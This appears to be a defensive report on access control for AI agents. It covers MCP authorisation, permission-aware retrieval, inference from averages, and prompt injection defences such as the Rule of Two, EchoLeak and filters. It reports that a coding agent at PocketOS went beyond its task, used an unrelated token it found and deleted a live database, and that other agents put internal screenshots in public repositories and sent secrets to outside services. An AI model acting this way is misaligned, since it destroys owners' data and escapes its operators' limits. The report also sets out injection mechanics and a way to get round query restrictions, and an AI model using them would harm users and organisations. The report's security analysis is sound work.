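The Model Context Protocol has adopted several of these ideas. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the system holding the data checks it.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol required clients to specify which server they want a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. For example, an employee might connect an assistant to a fraudulent travel-booking server. Without this restriction, that server could present the token it received to the company's accounting server. If the token is valid only for the travel-booking server, the accounting server can reject it.

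In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added a way for a server to request further permissions during a task. For example, a user can let an assistant read invoices at first, and decide whether to let it change them only when it tries to.

The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers' summary on the protocol's blog lists "authorization hardening" among the changes. Descope, which sells identity software, counts six proposals on authorisation. It describes the system as mostly unchanged, with additions that formalise what well-run servers already did. The revision also adds Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company's central login system control which servers its employees' AI applications may use.

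Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* announced that the protocol would drop its opening handshake and sessions. Each request must be self-contained, which suits checking permissions at every call. However, applications can still store information between requests, which could include an old permission decision.

The protocol cannot settle every question about who may do what. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical connection can involve a user, a host application, and several clients and servers, sometimes in different organisations. A server may check a token correctly and then query a database through its own account, which has unrestricted access. Each server's owner also has to define sensible permissions. If the only permission available is "full access", even a token that complies with the standard will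 grant it.

Standards for agent identity in general are less developed. In May 2026 the six agencies called them immature and noted that rules written for people do not always work for agents. For now they point organisations to frameworks such as NIST's zero trust architecture. That framework covers users, devices and services in general, so an organisation still has to decide how to record that an agent acted for Maria and passed part of the job to another agent.

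### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent found a key that nobody had meant to give it and used the key to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day, and Railway, the hosting company, responded with its own. The two accounts agree on the main events but disagree about the permissions.

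According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

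Rental businesses opened on Saturday morning without records of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane's company restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against taking destructive actions unless asked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The commands the agent ran are better evidence, and Railway confirms that it found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the live volume.

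Crane and Railway disagree over whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies on Railway's behalf that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest type available and covered the entire account. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required.

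Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists only limits on where an ordinary token works. He mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications acting for a user. PocketOS needed to change domains, presumably for its live service. A token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the database there, so PocketOS would also have needed a limit on which operations the token could perform. After the incident, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what the company planned to change (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*), and another user there was still asking for scoped keys.

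The loss turned out to be temporary. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered it and keeps separate backups at another site. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane also says the data has been restored. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company now applies the same delay to commands sent by programs.

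Both accounts come from interested parties. Crane was angry with his supplier and had contacted lawyers, and Railway's article also promotes the company's products for AI agents. But the two accounts agree on the facts that matter most for permissions.

Limiting the token to domain changes would have prevented the deletion, as would having it expire once the domains were set up. PocketOS could also have kept its tokens out of files the agent could read. A separate identity for the agent would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a token that belonged to someone else. An agent's real permissions include those of every credential it can find, so anyone who reviews only the agent's own account will underestimate them.

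PocketOS had put safety rules in the agent's instructions, and Crane now argues that such rules are only advisory and that the systems receiving commands must enforce the limits. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's Model Context Protocol server, which issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. These are improvements, but they don't support his claim that an agent therefore cannot go rogue. It could still choose the wrong tool from the set, and if it can run commands on the user's machine, it could still use an old token left there.

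### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

People use agents for work they cannot plan in detail, so a list of permissions written in advance will often be incomplete. Suppose a task needs 20 permissions and the person setting it up has a 95% chance of anticipating each one. The chance of anticipating all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of such tasks would stop at least once. After several interruptions, a busy manager may give the agent full access. People easily accept a broad permission even for a simple, predictable job, as they did with the PocketOS token.

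Denying an agent access can also cause trouble. When the PocketOS agent ran into a credentials problem, it looked for a way around it. An agent with narrow permissions therefore needs a clear way to request more, and should not be able to get at keys that grant broader access.

Granting permissions as the need arises partly answers the objection. In the example above, each task lacks one permission on average. If the 12 clerks each give the agent ten tasks a day, somebody has to consider about 120 requests, which takes an hour at 30 seconds each. That may be acceptable across a department, but people who approve 120 requests a day will soon stop reading them. They will do better if the system grants minor requests under a fixed rule and refers only serious ones to a person. Each permission should expire when its task ends, because permissions left in place will gradually give the agent the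 broad access the company was trying to avoid.

An organisation could instead record which permissions an agent uses during a trial and grant only those. This works well for repetitive jobs, but a two-week trial may miss a task that occurs only at the end of the financial year. The record may also include permissions that the agent used but didn't need.

Open-ended work often becomes predictable once someone has investigated the problem. An agent could examine a fault with read-only permission, then propose specific changes. After a person approves them, the system can issue tokens for those changes only. Railway similarly lets customers review a list of changes to a project before any of them take effect. The investigation may still require access to a lot of confidential data, so this approach protects against unwanted changes better than against leaks.

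The objection is strongest for work such as programming, where an agent may need to create, change and delete things repeatedly before it finds a solution. Approving every step would remove most of the benefit. Such an agent can have broad permissions in a test environment that contains nothing valuable and no credentials for anything outside it. PocketOS's agent could have deleted every volume in staging without affecting any car rentals, as long as staging shared no storage with the live service.

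The six agencies suggest increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, and reducing them after failures. Each stage gives the organisation some evidence for deciding whether to move to the next, though handling 500 invoices correctly shows little about how an agent would handle a payment. Some tasks will remain unsuitable for agents. If nobody can describe what an agent might need to change on a live system, the organisation can't judge the risk of allowing the change, and a person should do that part of the work.

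## Keeping an AI assistant from showing data to people who may not see it

Narrow permissions limit what an assistant can read, but its answers can still reach the wrong person. Whether the personnel assistant described earlier may mention a salary depends on who will read the reply, which the database that supplied the figure does not record. Most office assistants retrieve documents to answer questions, so a document's permissions have to stay attached to its contents at every step between the original file and the answer.

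### How a question passes through retrieval

Suppose a software company has an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. Bob works in customer support and is allowed to read the product roadmap and the support tickets. Alice works in finance and is allowed to read the roadmap and the salary file. Bob asks what will change for customers next quarter.

Before anyone can ask a question, an indexing program copies each document, cuts it into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When Bob asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

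| Step | What happens | How permissions can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | A program copies documents into a searchable index | It copies the text but not the list of people who may read it |
| Search | The system finds the passages closest in meaning to the question | It searches under its own account, which can read everything |
| Permission filter | The system removes passages that the user may not read | The permissions are out of date, or cover only the person asking |
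| Model input | The system places the remaining passages beside the question | Notes from earlier conversations come in without a check |
| Answer | The model writes a reply | The reply appears where other people can read it |
| Log | The system stores the question, the passages and the reply | Maintenance staff can read all three |

Indexing creates a second copy of the company's documents, which needs its own protection. The indexing program usually runs under a service account with broad access, so it will also copy a salary spreadsheet that somebody left in the wrong folder. The embeddings need protection as well as the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that attackers can recover the approximate content of a passage from its embedding, even if the index does not store the text. Deleting a document may not remove the risk immediately. *Protection Is Not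 One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which deleted embeddings stayed in a common type of index, and could still be converted into text, until someone rebuilt the index.

A filter also repeats any mistakes in the permissions it relies on. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, cites a November 2024 report that customers had found Microsoft Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. An assistant can expose such files while following every permission correctly, if someone accidentally shared a folder with the whole company. Few employees would have come across the folder by themselves, but a search by meaning finds it when someone asks about pay.

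### Filtering before the search, after it, or not at all

The system can apply the permission filter before or after the search. Suppose the index holds 10,000 passages and Bob may read 500 of them. If the system filters afterwards, it finds the ten closest passages and discards those he may not read. If permissions are unrelated to meaning, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten are forbidden and Bob gets no answer. The system would have to fetch 200 passages to keep ten on average. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes the same weakness in working databases.

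Filtering before the search lets a single search find as many results as the user needs. The database described in *TigerVector* (2025) does this by marking every item that qualifies and then checking each candidate against the marks. A company can also build a separate index for each role, but it must then store a passage once for every role that may read it. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that filtering after the search is more efficient for people who may read most of the data.

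Filtering after the search can also be safer when permissions change. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tests ways of hiding planted false documents from a retrieval system. On one database, the documents still appeared in roughly 29% to 48% of searches made immediately after they were hidden when the filter was inside the index, but in none when it ran after the search. Removing Bob's access to a confidential document relies on the same kind of update, so with a filter inside the index he might briefly keep seeing it.

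A sensible design therefore filters before the search, to get complete results, and checks the few selected passages again just before they enter the model's input. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a protocol that includes this second check. The check must use the current permissions, because an outdated copy would not show recent changes.

Which program does the filtering also matters. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared a filter in application code with one inside the database. The application filter leaked another customer's documents in two of 1,000 simulated queries, and the database filter in none. They modelled the programming errors themselves, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. But the reason for the difference is sound, because a programmer adding a feature can forget to call the application's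 filter, whereas the database applies its own to every query.

The remaining option is to give the model everything and ask it to withhold what the reader may not see. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 artificial workplace conversations. Each assistant spoke for one employee in a group of 20. Its notes on that person mixed private facts, such as a health condition, with useful ones, such as a preference for lighter schedules. A colleague then asked a work question to which a careless answer would disclose private facts.

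| Model | Leaks with no privacy instruction | Leaks with the strictest instruction | Useful answers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 9% | 82%, 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 9% | 75%, 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 51% | 81%, 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 54% | 67%, 64% |

Even in the best result, one answer in 11 contained a leak, and the instruction made the assistant noticeably less useful. Explaining the rules better may not be enough. When the researchers separately asked the stronger models who was in the group and who should know the private fact, the models often answered correctly about conversations in which they had leaked it. The conversations were synthetic and another language model judged the leaks, so the percentages may not hold in a real office.

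Software can also inspect the finished answer, but it has trouble recognising a secret that has been reworded. Liu and colleagues set up a filter that blocked copied phrases. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such filters also cannot detect whether an answer came from a document the reader is not allowed to open.

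| Method | Does forbidden text reach the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | No, if permissions are current | Changes may take effect late |
| Filter after the search | No, if permissions are current | Too few results for people with limited access |
| Ask the model to withhold | Yes, every time | The model sometimes discloses it anyway |

Asking the model to withhold information is still useful because filters can only pass or block whole documents or passages. If a note contains both a colleague's availability and the illness that explains it, the model can mention only the availability, and usually will. Asking is a reasonable second precaution for material that everyone present could see without serious harm.

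### Alice and Bob in a shared channel

So far only Bob has been reading the answers. If he and Alice ask their question in a shared channel, the assistant may use only what both of them are allowed to read.

| Document | Alice may read it | Bob may read it | May appear in an answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Yes | No | No |
| Roadmap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support tickets | No | Yes | No |

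Many systems check only the permissions of the person who asks. If Alice asks whether the company can afford everything on the roadmap, such a system retrieves the salaries, which she is allowed to see, and posts an answer based on them that Bob, who isn't allowed to see them, can also read. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone involved before any text enters the model's input. For an email, that means every recipient. If a document fails the check, the system should leave it out, or ask its user for explicit consent if a person will review the draft.

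If the assistant uses only documents that everyone in a channel may read, its answers get worse as the channel grows. If a channel has 20 members who can each read 90% of the company's documents, and their permissions are unrelated, only about 12% of the documents (0.9²⁰) are open to all of them. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, but one contractor with very little access can reduce the shared set to almost nothing. In that case, the assistant could answer in the channel from the shared documents and send Alice the rest privately.

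Access checks can easily miss people who join a conversation later. If Carol joins next week and can scroll back, she can read an answer that the system checked only against Alice's and Bob's permissions. The company can prevent this by hiding older messages from new members or by checking answers against the permissions of everyone who could be allowed to join.

Telling the model who should not receive a piece of information does not reliably prevent leaks. When Ruzzetti and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5 in a separate comparison, it still leaked information in 14% of private conversations and 27% of group conversations.

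### How permitted facts can reveal a forbidden one

Bhatt and colleagues say their design provably protects confidentiality. It can guarantee that nobody receives text from a document they are not allowed to open, but readers may still work out restricted facts from the facts they are allowed to see.

Suppose a company hides individual salaries but lets managers ask for averages. A manager learns that the average salary in a team of ten is 62,000, and that the average for nine of them is 60,000. The ten earn 620,000 in total and the nine earn 540,000, so the tenth person earns 80,000. The manager can work out a hidden salary without asking for it, even though the permission filter was correct to allow both answers.

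The obvious remedy is a minimum group size, but groups of nine and ten would both meet a minimum of five. The company could also refuse a question if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. That blocks this pair of questions, but three others get around it. Number the team from 1 to 10, with the 80,000 salary belonging to person 10:

1. The mean for persons 1 to 5 and person 10 is 65,000, which makes a total of 390,000.
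2. The mean for persons 6 to 9 and person 10 is 62,000, which makes a total of 310,000.
3. The mean for persons 1 to 9 is 60,000, which makes a total of 540,000.

The first two totals together count persons 1 to 9 once and person 10 twice. Subtracting the third total leaves 160,000, twice person 10's salary. Every group has at least five people, and any two groups differ in at least five members.

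A cap on the number of questions makes this slower, but two managers can pool their answers, and one manager can ask more after the cap resets. To rule it out, the system would have to compare each new question with every answer it had ever given to anyone, and with outside facts such as a published staff budget. For a team of ten, it is simpler to offer only a fixed list of statistics that someone has checked in advance as a set, so that nobody can choose the groups.

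An AI assistant makes such combinations more likely because the user no longer has to plan them. Someone who asks how their pay compares with the team's might set off a dozen queries, and the model could do the subtraction while working out its answer.

Facts in ordinary text can be combined in the same way, but rules about group sizes don't apply to them. The roadmap might show that the company will drop a product in June, and the support tickets might show that one engineer works only on maintaining it. Bob is allowed to read both. If the assistant combines them, he learns that a colleague's job may be at risk, perhaps before she does. Someone therefore has to consider which collections of documents the assistant may search together, as well as who may read each document.

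### What differential privacy can and cannot do

Differential privacy deals with the salary problem by adding random noise to answers. A calculation M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, changing one person's salary can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so nobody can infer much about that salary from the result.

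Suppose the system treats every salary as lying between 0 and 100,000. One person can then change the mean of ten salaries by at most 10,000. A standard method adds noise whose average size is that amount divided by ε, or 10,000 when ε is 1. The manager might see 55,000 or 74,000 instead of 62,000. Repeating the subtraction with two noisy means multiplies the noise, so the estimate of the tenth salary will be wrong by about 150,000 on average. The noise protects the salary but also makes the mean much less useful. For 1,000 employees, the average noise would be only 100, and the mean would be accurate enough to publish.

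Each further answer weakens the protection. In the standard accounting, 20 answers at ε = 1 add up to ε = 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million. The system therefore has to limit the total ε for each dataset, and either stop answering at that limit or add much more noise to each answer. It should also store each answer and reuse it when the question is repeated, because a user who received fresh noise 100 times could average most of it away.

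Differential privacy suits statistics about large groups, which are a small part of what people ask a workplace assistant. It does not decide who may read a document, and it cannot help with a question that needs an exact fact, such as the renewal date of a contract. It also protects single records better than secrets that appear in many places. A business strategy may appear in dozens of related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that training a model on company data with enough noise to hide all of them would make the model useless.

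### Memory, logs, training and outside providers

An assistant with memory can carry a fact past the filter. Alice asks privately whether the company can afford two more engineers, and the assistant saves a note that finance has frozen pay. A week later Bob asks about hiring in the shared channel, and the note goes into the model's input. The note is new text, so it has no list of permitted readers unless the system creates one. The safest rule is to give each note the combined restrictions of everything in the model's input when the model wrote it. This rule is correct, although it will inconveniently limit many notes to private conversations.

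Logs have the same problem, because a full log of Alice's conversation contains the salaries that the assistant retrieved for her. The system can instead record which documents and versions it used and whose permissions it checked. An investigator with the right access can then look up the text. This works only while the company keeps the old versions, so some organisations will prefer a full log that very few people can open.

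Fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on company documents mixes them so that no later filter can separate them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. The software company could train a model on the roadmap and give it to both Alice and Bob, or train it on the roadmap and the salaries and give it only to Alice. With thousands of documents and employees, finding the largest workable combination is NP-complete, so the researchers use a shortcut. They take each existing access list as a possible group of users, find all the documents that group may read, and pick the best result. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product. If Alice later loses access to the salaries, the company has to take the model away from her too. Bhatt and colleagues leave such changes to future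 work.

The model may run on an outside provider's computers. The permission filter checks the people who will read the answer, but the provider also receives the question and every retrieved passage. Staff who paste documents into an unapproved chatbot send them out with no filter. Contracts can limit what a provider keeps but cannot prevent its mistakes. AI Central, a blog that summarises news about AI, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had posted 53 user-uploaded images on public hosting sites. OpenAI could not notify the affected users because it could not match the images to accounts.

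Removing names from text before sending it out helps only partly. Liu and colleagues cite a method that still had leakage rates of 0.17 on one set of test data and 0.33 on another. An organisation can avoid sending text out by running a small model on its own machines, but Ruzzetti and colleagues found that small models leaked more in conversation and responded less to privacy instructions. An organisation that uses a small model therefore depends even more on its permission filter.

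### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, told customers that a bug in its Model Context Protocol server might have let users at one organisation see another's data. That was a failure of the permission filter. In most cases security companies reported in 2026, however, the assistant had permission to read the data, then put it somewhere else.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the security company Glow found AI agents had put internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories. Programmers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change so that colleagues can review it. The agents worked from a command line, which offered no way to attach an image in a private repository, so they stored the images in public ones and linked to them. Some showed client information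 and financial data. In 93% of cases the public repository was under a developer's own username, where an employer would be less likely to look. At one company, the workaround became part of the agents' reusable instructions, and many agents then followed it for every task.

Saved settings caused another leak. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro searched public repositories for a settings file created by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the whole command in that file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 passwords, keys and similar secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the 103,617 that contained the file. It also found secrets in conversation transcripts and agents' memory files. Common scanning tools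 miss many of these secrets because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two further cases from NordLayer, a security company. In the first, a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held live passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the settings stored in the computer's environment, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed passwords.

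In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, a system for company documents, but the organisation's official connector appeared to block access. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

These findings come from a vendor, NordLayer, which collected them with AI Scout, a product it sells for monitoring employees' use of AI. TechRadar does not name the organisations or cite anyone else who examined the evidence. Still, both mechanisms are believable and have ordinary remedies. In the first case, the company could have kept the one token the assistant needed apart from the others. In the second, the restriction applied to the connector and not to the documents, so any other route to them bypassed it. To keep those pages away from AI tools, the company had to make Confluence itself reject the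 token.

### What the breach surveys count

Individual cases do not show how common such leaks are. The most often quoted figure, from IBM's annual report on data breaches, is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports on a sample of 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that they came from 16 countries and 17 industries. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it. Because the sample includes only breached organisations, the survey cannot show what share of all organisations suffer a breach.

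Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that about one in five organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked controls such as role-based access. That means about 120 of the 602 organisations reported an incident, and about 110 of those lacked such controls. The previous year's figures were similar. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that 13% of organisations had an AI-related breach and only 3% of those had proper controls.

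The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations lack such controls overall. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 40% of the organisations, about 241 of the 602, used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures use the same definition, about ten of those 241 (4%) had an AI incident, compared with about 110 of the other 361 (31%). But the definitions may differ, and people who have just had an incident are more likely to describe their controls as inadequate. Organisations with good access controls probably also have other good security practices, which may explain part of the difference.

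IBM's figure of 43% for unapproved AI tools is harder to use because Help Net Security reports it as a share of security incidents, while AI Central reports it as a share of AI-related breaches. If each organisation had one incident, the figure would represent about 259 organisations in the first case and about 52 in the second.

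## Guarding against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

Most of the leaks in the previous section happened without an attacker. An outsider may be able to cause the same kind of leak on purpose through prompt injection, for example by emailing instructions to an agent that reads its owner's mail.

### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor who types commands instead of a name may get the database to run them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the text, so it can only treat the text as something to search for.

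Language models have no equivalent, as David C explained for the NCSC in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives one stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. His example is recruitment software that asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The question and the CV arrive in the same stream, so if the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model has no built-in mechanism for treating that sentence only as data.

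Developers can mark where the data begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. Both make an attack harder, but the marks are only more text, and training makes the model likely but not certain to respect them.

A new data connector can let in instructions as well as data. When a company connects an agent to its support tickets so that it can read customers' complaints, every customer gains a way to give the agent instructions. Making the connector read-only doesn't prevent this, because tickets the agent can't edit can still influence what it does. Outsiders' text also appears in some sources that look internal, such as calendar invitations, supplier invoices and error logs that record what a visitor typed.

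The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, says an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and has a way to send data out.

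The third is the easiest to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to open web pages, and a request for a page can carry data in the address. A link that the agent gives its user can also send data this way if the user clicks it. This is one reason to restrict an agent's outbound access.

Willison lists cases in more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. They could not make the model reliably ignore the planted text, so they usually blocked the route by which data could be sent out.

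A vendor can do this only within its own product. If an employee connects a mail reader from one vendor and a web tool from another, the combination may meet all three conditions without either vendor knowing. A single connector can also meet all three, as in the GitHub case described earlier, where the connector could read public reports that anyone may file, open private files and publish changes.

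### The Rule of Two, applied to an email assistant

Hidden instructions can do harm even when no data is stolen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an assistant checks a mailbox for urgent messages. A marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though no data leaves the company.

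Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening Willison's conditions. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work alone, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

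Suppose a sales manager has an assistant with four connectors.

| Connector | A: untrustworthy input | B: private data | C: changing or sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Yes, from anyone who writes | Yes | No |
| Search company files | Some, in suppliers' documents | Yes | No |
| Browse the web | Yes | No | Yes, because a request can carry data |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |

Any assistant that reads ordinary email already has properties A and B. Disconnecting the company files would reduce what an attacker could steal, but the assistant could still read the private data in the mailbox. The manager therefore has to give up C by removing both the connector for sending email and the web browser, since an attacker could use either to send data out. The assistant can instead save drafts for her to check and send herself.

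Meta also considers giving up A or B. Without A, the assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, but a sales manager needs to hear from new customers, and a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message. Without B, the assistant would have no access to real mail, so it would be useful only for testing. As a compromise, the assistant could send messages on its own to a fixed list of colleagues. Private data would then stay inside the company, although a planted message could still mislead those colleagues.

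An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session, as long as it doesn't change back. For example, it could research a customer on the web, lose its web access, and then open the company's files. Any hidden instruction from the web would still be in the model's input, so the agent must not regain web access until it starts a new session.

Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, and people may approve an action without reading the warning. An agent with only A and C can still send spam. The rule also depends on what counts as sensitive. If an agent can delete the only copy of a public price list, the file store is a sensitive system even though nothing in it is secret.

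### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that a widely used product could meet all three of Willison's conditions. Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the flaw to a combination of features: an outsider could send an email, Copilot could read it alongside the organisation's own content, the model could follow instructions in what it read, and data could leave the organisation.

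The victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). In a controlled test, the researchers got Copilot to retrieve data from outside the malicious email and send it where an attacker could see it. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

According to *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Outsiders cannot tell from the repair how safe Copilot is now. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the model may have mistaken the planted text for a user's request, or may have recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. Investigators would need Microsoft's records of its defences and the repair to find the cause and measure the remaining risk. If a repair only blocks the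 route by which data leaves, the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

Researchers reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in June 2025 that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from the provider's computers, so an organisation monitoring its own network and devices might have seen no sign of the theft. A fix followed in early August, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no evidence of a public campaign against real victims.

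### Training, filters and confirmation

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by attacking them and using the successful attacks as training examples. A larger set of attacks may not give better protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each set and tried new attacks on 40 tasks they already knew to be weak spots. The copy trained on the larger set failed in up to 19 tasks, and the other in up to 11.

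Forty tasks is a small sample, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it to the attacking tool finding one trick that works and then rewording it, so training on the results fixes only a few weaknesses. They built a system that rewards the tool for finding new techniques, and tested the resulting models on AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

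A filter is a separate program that checks incoming text and blocks anything suspicious. David C advises against filters that look for known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Attackers have defeated many filters by adapting to them.

Filters can also keep an agent from finishing the user's task. In one of the AgentDojo tests that Help Net Security reports, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained model. But the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the filter discards a whole email or document, including any facts the agent needed.

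Even an excellent filter lets some attacks through. Suppose a company receives a million messages a year, of which 10,000 are hostile. A filter that stops 99% of the hostile messages catches 9,900 and lets 100 through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 990,000 legitimate messages, that adds another 9,900 to the quarantine folder. Half the messages in the folder would then be legitimate, and staff would soon get used to releasing them.

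An attacker can also keep trying. If each hostile message independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. For this reason, Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

User confirmation is the third common defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The tests covered realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not prompt injection specifically. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, the rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

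This kind of confirmation relies on the model to recognise when it should ask, and a model following hidden instructions may not. It is safer for the program that sends the email to require approval for every message, whatever the model does. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and text from the pending command, not the agent's description of it, because an agent's account can conceal an attack. Dziemian and colleagues counted most attacks as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of them, and thousands met this standard.

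### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

Designers can instead assume that hidden instructions will sometimes work on the model that reads them, and prevent that model from taking any action. David C thinks designers should concentrate on limits of this kind. He passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

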